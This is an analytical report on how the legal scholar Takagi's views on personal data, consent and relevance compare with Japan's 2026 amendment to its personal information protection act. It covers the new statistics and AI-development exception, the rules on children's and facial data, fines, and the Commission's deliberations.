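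Takagi thinks the groups' reasoning resembles Mori's. He also cites In-ho Lee, a law professor at Chung-Ang University, who argued in 2023 that people have a right to take part in the processing of their data but not to control it directly. Lee complained that Korean law protected personal information almost absolutely, as if all of it were secret.

The case supports Takagi's conclusion more than his theory. The Korean court had recognised a right to self-determination over personal information in 2005 but still let the exception stand. So a country can apparently allow statistics without consent while keeping the idea of self-determination that Takagi wants Japan to give up.

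### The Suica question

The suspicion that Takagi had changed sides goes back to the Suica controversy of 2013. JR East had given Hitachi its travel-card records, with the names removed, so that Hitachi could produce marketing reports about stations. Takagi was known as a critic of such practices.

In his defence, he says he objected to the lack of legal control over the records, not to the statistics. He adds that Japan's consent rule hindered a harmless purpose. Under his current argument, JR East could have shared the records without asking passengers if the law had required Hitachi to keep them secure and use them only for statistics.

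This is consistent with his proposals for medicine, but those begin in 2016, so they cannot show what he thought in 2013.

### His comment in spring 2025

The Commission published its first proposal to relax consent for statistics on 5 February 2025, according to its timeline of the review. Takagi commented, but the entries in the April digest are unnamed. In one entry that resembles his views, the commenter asks the Commission to separate "processing AI" from generative AI, and argues that developing generative AI, running a search engine and providing cloud services do not involve handling personal data. For processing AI and statistical analysis, the commenter accepts duties to publish details and sign agreements, but argues that the rule for statistics should ban measures or decisions instead of re-identification.

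Takagi certainly supports the ban on decisions. The title of his blog post of 19 April 2025 gives it as the condition on which the 1997 recommendation allows data to be reused for statistics. But another commenter could have shared that view, and the rest of the entry cannot safely be attributed to him.

A ban on re-identification could hinder researchers who follow a drug's effects over several years, because they may need to match one patient's records from different hospitals. It could also miss some of the decisions that worry Takagi, because a company can show different prices to different devices without learning who owns them. A ban on such decisions would cover the prices and permit the matching. It would not stop a researcher from looking up a neighbour's illness, so a law meant to protect confidentiality would also need a rule against that.

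## Which of his views did the Commission and lawmakers take up?

The act that parliament passed in July 2026 lets organisations share personal data for statistics, and for some AI development, without asking the people concerned. Takagi had been proposing this for medical research since at least 2016. His other main proposal, that data must be relevant to the decisions organisations base on them, does not appear to be in the act.

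### A new test for consent

The interim summary came out on 27 June 2024, two weeks after the Commission filed Takagi's first opinion. In its paper of 22 January 2025, the Commission explained that it had approached consent at that stage by asking whether a use of data would benefit society or serve the public interest, which is the idea behind the law's existing exceptions. A drug study might pass that test, but a retailer's analysis of its sales probably would not.

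Under Takagi's theory, the argument covers the retailer too, because it depends only on whether anyone makes a decision about the people in the data. The chronology in his January slides omits the interim summary, going from his June opinion directly to the Commission's October paper.

In its September 2024 response to the public comments, the Commission wrote that businesses were using profiling more, that the risk to people's rights was growing, and that the rules needed updating. In its October paper, it asked experts and organisations basic questions, including which risks the law should address and what part people should play in the use of their data. The Commission wanted a common basis for settling the items in the interim summary and, in the longer run, for reviewing the private-sector and public-sector rules together.

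According to the December digest, those who saw people's involvement as a way of keeping companies in check agreed that it is necessary when a use directly affects someone, and not essential otherwise. Those who saw it as a right were divided. Some accepted that it was not needed for statistics, while others thought people should in principle be able to permit or refuse any use. According to the minutes of the January 2025 study group meeting, the secretary-general also reported remarks that wrong evaluation (risk A) is the central risk and that loss of control (risk D) is a different kind of thing. Takagi holds both views, but the secretary-general presented them as individual opinions.

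In the January paper the Commission added a second test alongside public benefit, which was whether a use directly affects the person's rights and interests. Under this test it suggested dropping the consent requirement for statistics, including AI development that can be classed as statistics. Four months earlier the Commission had cited profiling as a reason to update the rules. In January it listed profiling as a topic for continuing discussion, together with data portability and the question of which information the law should cover.

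Takagi told the study group that the Commission avoided the word "decision" but meant the same thing when it spoke of effects on a person. But the two ideas differ, because a leak of medical records directly affects patients even though nobody has decided anything about them. The Commission's wording therefore allows confidentiality to count as an interest in its own right, so people who reject Takagi's ranking of interests can also accept it.

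### The proposals of early 2025

The Commission published its detailed proposal on consent on 5 February 2025 and the full set on 5 March. Its slides of 24 April 2025 list three changes besides the statistics exception. A company could share data where this is clearly not against the person's will, as when a booking site gives a guest's name to the hotel. The exceptions for protecting life and public health, which had applied only when asking for consent was difficult, would also apply when there was another good reason not to ask. Hospitals would also qualify for the academic research exception.

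The hotel exception addresses Takagi's complaint about sharing personal data when a contract plainly requires it. The Commission did not propose his remedy of letting companies define each file by its task.

The comments on the statistics exception were mostly about its limits. One commenter called it the proposal that industry had been waiting for, but said it had to come with fines and lawsuits by consumer groups. Another wanted the Commission to treat AI, including generative AI, as statistics by default and to specify any exceptions. A third objected to companies using people's information without their knowledge, and wanted the government to license or register such companies. The Commission kept its narrower wording on AI and did not propose licensing.

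### From policy to act

The Commission set out what the bill should contain in its reform policy of 9 January, *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026). The Cabinet approved the bill and sent it to parliament on 7 April. A lower house committee passed it on 21 May and an upper house committee on 8 July, and the full upper house enacted it on 10 July, according to Miyake's *個人情報保護法ニュースNo21 令和8年改正法成立 衆参附帯決議* (2026). The ruling coalition led by the Liberal Democratic Party had support from two opposition parties, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026).

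The government promulgated the act on 17 July as Act No. 56 of 2026. Most of it will take effect within two years of that date. Some provisions, mainly on penalties, start on 17 January 2027, according to Watanabe's *個人情報保護法ニュースNo22 令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布* (2026). According to PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026), the law also binds companies abroad that handle information about people in Japan in order to offer them goods or services. A foreign AI developer may therefore have to follow it.

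According to Miyake's account of the debates, the main dispute in parliament was whether the statistics exception should let organisations acquire and share medical histories and other sensitive information without consent, even with names and addresses attached. Members also asked about deleting such information and the risk that someone could identify people from a trained model. Each house passed a resolution with 14 requests to the government, and Miyake expects these to shape the detailed rules.

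### What the statistics exception allows

On 1 October 2026, the Commission's secretariat described the enacted exception in *政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方（案）について②*, a paper on the rules still to be written. The exception lets a developer collect sensitive personal information that is already public, such as a mention of someone's illness on a web page. It also lets an organisation hand personal data to another without consent, even for a purpose other than the one it originally announced. In both cases, the data must be needed for producing statistics or similar results.

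AI development qualifies if the resulting model no longer corresponds to particular individuals. The developer must also have arrangements to prevent other uses and unlawful sharing, keep the data secure, stop anyone from restoring the original records, and delete data it no longer needs. A model that estimates the risk of loan default from millions of records could qualify if it retains nothing tied to particular borrowers, but a searchable index of named patients could not. Language models are harder to classify because the definition doesn't specify how much information about real people a model can retain and still qualify.

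The main conditions are these:

- **Publication.** The organisations must publish their names and what they intend to produce, in a form that people can easily find. The Commission can add further items by rule.
- **Written agreement.** A provider and a recipient must agree in writing that the data are only for producing statistics or similar results.
- **No other use.** Whoever receives or collects the data may not use them for anything else.
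- **No onward provision.** They may not pass the data on, with limited exceptions. They can use contractors, for example, and a developer that has collected public sensitive information may share it under the same exception.
- **Removal of risky data.** A provider must leave out high-risk data that the project does not need, unless removing them is technically difficult.

The last condition is relevant to the dispute over medical records. If names count as high-risk data, a hospital would usually have to remove them before sharing records for a study that didn't need them.

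These conditions overlap with Takagi's safeguards, although the Commission framed them differently.

| Point | What Takagi wanted | What the act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to sharing | Unnecessary if the law rules out decisions about the people in the data | Unnecessary if the conditions are met |
| Use by the recipient | No decisions about those people | No use except for statistics or similar results |
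| Onward provision | The law must stop the data from circulating | Banned, with limited exceptions |
| Requests from individuals | No duty to answer them | People can still ask organisations to stop using data or erase them |
| Later use of the results on someone | The data about that person must be relevant | No relevance requirement |

The act's ban on other uses is broader than the ban on decisions that Takagi wanted. It also stops a researcher from looking up a neighbour's illness out of curiosity, which Takagi's ban would not have done. Both bans would need an exception before anyone could warn a patient about a danger in their record.

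However, the ban covers the records but not later uses of the finished model, so a lender could obtain a model trained on shared records and use it to score applicants. Takagi would check at that point whether the data about each applicant were relevant, but the exception does not require this.

### Relevance and profiling

The Commission's January 2026 policy contains no relevance requirement, no right to stop decisions based on irrelevant data and no general rule on profiling. Watanabe's guide to the enacted law, *令和8年改正個人情報保護法* (2026), lists the provisions by article and has no chapter on any of the three. The lender that sets credit limits by musical taste would therefore face no new rule against doing so.

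The policy extends the law to data that allow someone to contact a particular person, such as an email address or the identifier in a browser cookie. Organisations may not misuse such data or obtain them dishonestly, even when the data do not count as personal information. This addresses unwanted approaches and fraud (risk B), which Takagi ranked as secondary. Parliament made a new rule for that risk but left his core concern largely to existing law.

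Takagi also wanted the Commission to intervene directly when organisations use unsuitable data, and the act strengthens its powers. The administrative law scholar Katsuya Uga explains in *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), an interview with the legal website BUSINESS LAWYERS, that the old conditions for issuing orders were too strict. In some twenty years, the Commission had issued only one emergency order, which requires no prior recommendation. It can now issue one when serious harm is imminent, whereas before, the harm had to have begun. Under the January 2026 policy, it can also order a company to protect the people affected, for example by telling them about the violation. But every order requires a breach of the law, and using irrelevant data is not in itself a breach.

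### Children, faces and fines

For children under 16, companies must normally get consent from a parent or other legal representative and send notices to that person. The rules also make it easier to demand that a company stop using a child's data. The March 2025 proposal would allow such demands without proof that the company had broken the law, with exceptions such as data collected with a parent's consent. Those who handle minors' data must give priority to the child's best interests.

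Takagi wanted the Commission itself to protect pupils from the use of irrelevant data. Under the new rules, a parent decides on the child's behalf, and many parents will find it as hard as anyone else to judge how an organisation uses a profile.

The rules on facial data cover measurements that software extracts to recognise a person, not ordinary photographs. A shop with face-recognition cameras must announce that it uses such data and for what purpose, and people can more easily demand that it stop. Organisations can also no longer share facial data on an opt-out basis, meaning without consent unless the person objects. Takagi did not discuss these rules in his January testimony. They resemble the right he wanted against irrelevant data because a person can object without first proving a breach. But the new right depends on the kind of data or the person's age, rather than on the decision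 for which the data is used, as Takagi wanted.

He did not discuss fines in that testimony either. Shimpo notes in *個人情報保護法の制度的課題と令和7年改正に向けた考察* that business groups had opposed them. Under the January 2026 policy, the Commission can take away what a company earned from certain serious violations if the case involves more than 1,000 people, the company failed to take reasonable care and the harm is more than minor. Misusing data obtained under the statistics exception is one of these violations, which gives Takagi's legal guarantee some force. Several commenters had called lawsuits by consumer groups essential to relaxing consent requirements, but the Commission left them out, saying their relationship to the APPI needed more work.

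Another ground for a fine is giving personal information to someone who is likely to use it for unjust discriminatory treatment. This is the closest the policy comes to Takagi's idea that bad decisions are discrimination. This ground would not apply to a lender that makes an unfair decision with its own data.

### Did he influence the result?

Takagi believed that the October paper had put his questions up for discussion, and the timing gives this some support. The Commission relied on public benefit in June 2024 and added direct effects on the person in January 2025, after receiving his written answer in November. The secretary-general told the study group that the Commission had seldom directly considered whether people need to be involved when a use does not affect them. Takagi, who spoke next, said this matched his own proposal.

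But his testimony could not have caused the change. The secretary-general had described the new approach before Takagi spoke, and the Commission published its paper the next day. Takagi's written opinions may have helped, but the secretariat had heard many others in the autumn. It reported the idea as one that speakers shared and did not credit him.

Others wanted the same result for their own reasons. Companies had asked the Digital Agency for relief from consent requirements in April 2024. In a regulatory reform plan adopted in June 2025, the Cabinet told the Commission to consider the consent rules for statistics, public health and hospital research, and in December it included the change for AI development in its national AI plan. By the time the Commission settled its final policy, the exception was part of the government's wider programme for data and AI.

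Businesses did not necessarily want to rethink the law as Takagi proposed. The Japan Association of New Economy (2024) replied to the October paper in *「個人情報保護法のいわゆる3年ごと見直しの検討の充実に向けた視点」について*, saying that its comments assumed the law's basic framework would continue. It also urged caution about new rules on biometric and children's data. The act kept that framework but relaxed its consent requirements, so on consent it is closer to what the association asked for than to Takagi's theory.

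The study group members who responded to his testimony were mostly sympathetic. Takanori Ida, a behavioural economist, agreed with his criticism of informational self-control theory and added that people have limited capacity to make rational choices about their data. Mieko Tanno, from an association of consumer advisers, said the talk had greatly impressed her, though she also asked for a system consumers could trust. Ryosuke Annaka of the drug makers' association endorsed his slide on the problems with medical data. Joji Shishido, the constitutional scholar, liked the idea of checking relevance against clearly stated purposes, but thought the group still had to work out how a doctor's duty of confidentiality fits with the reuse of records.

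Keisuke Murakami, a senior official in the group's secretariat, questioned whether individuals were the ones holding data back. He suggested that car makers, hospitals and phone companies might be unwilling to share it. If so, removing the consent requirement may release less data than Takagi and the business groups expect.

The European Union limited how far Japan could change its rules. The secretary-general said that nobody was calling for Japan to give up the EU's recognition of its data protection as adequate, and that keeping it means following how the GDPR works in practice and adjusting Japanese rules to match. This applies to special laws on particular fields as well as to the APPI. European law also influenced some details, such as the age limit of 16, for which the March 2025 proposal cited the GDPR and the Commission's existing guidance.

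The constraint did not require Japan to keep consent for everything, since the GDPR does not require it for everything either. Takagi considered Japanese law stricter than the GDPR on this point, although one commenter in the Commission's April slides thought the APPI already allowed more overall. The constraint also does not explain the lack of a relevance requirement, because adopting one would have brought Japanese law closer to European law.
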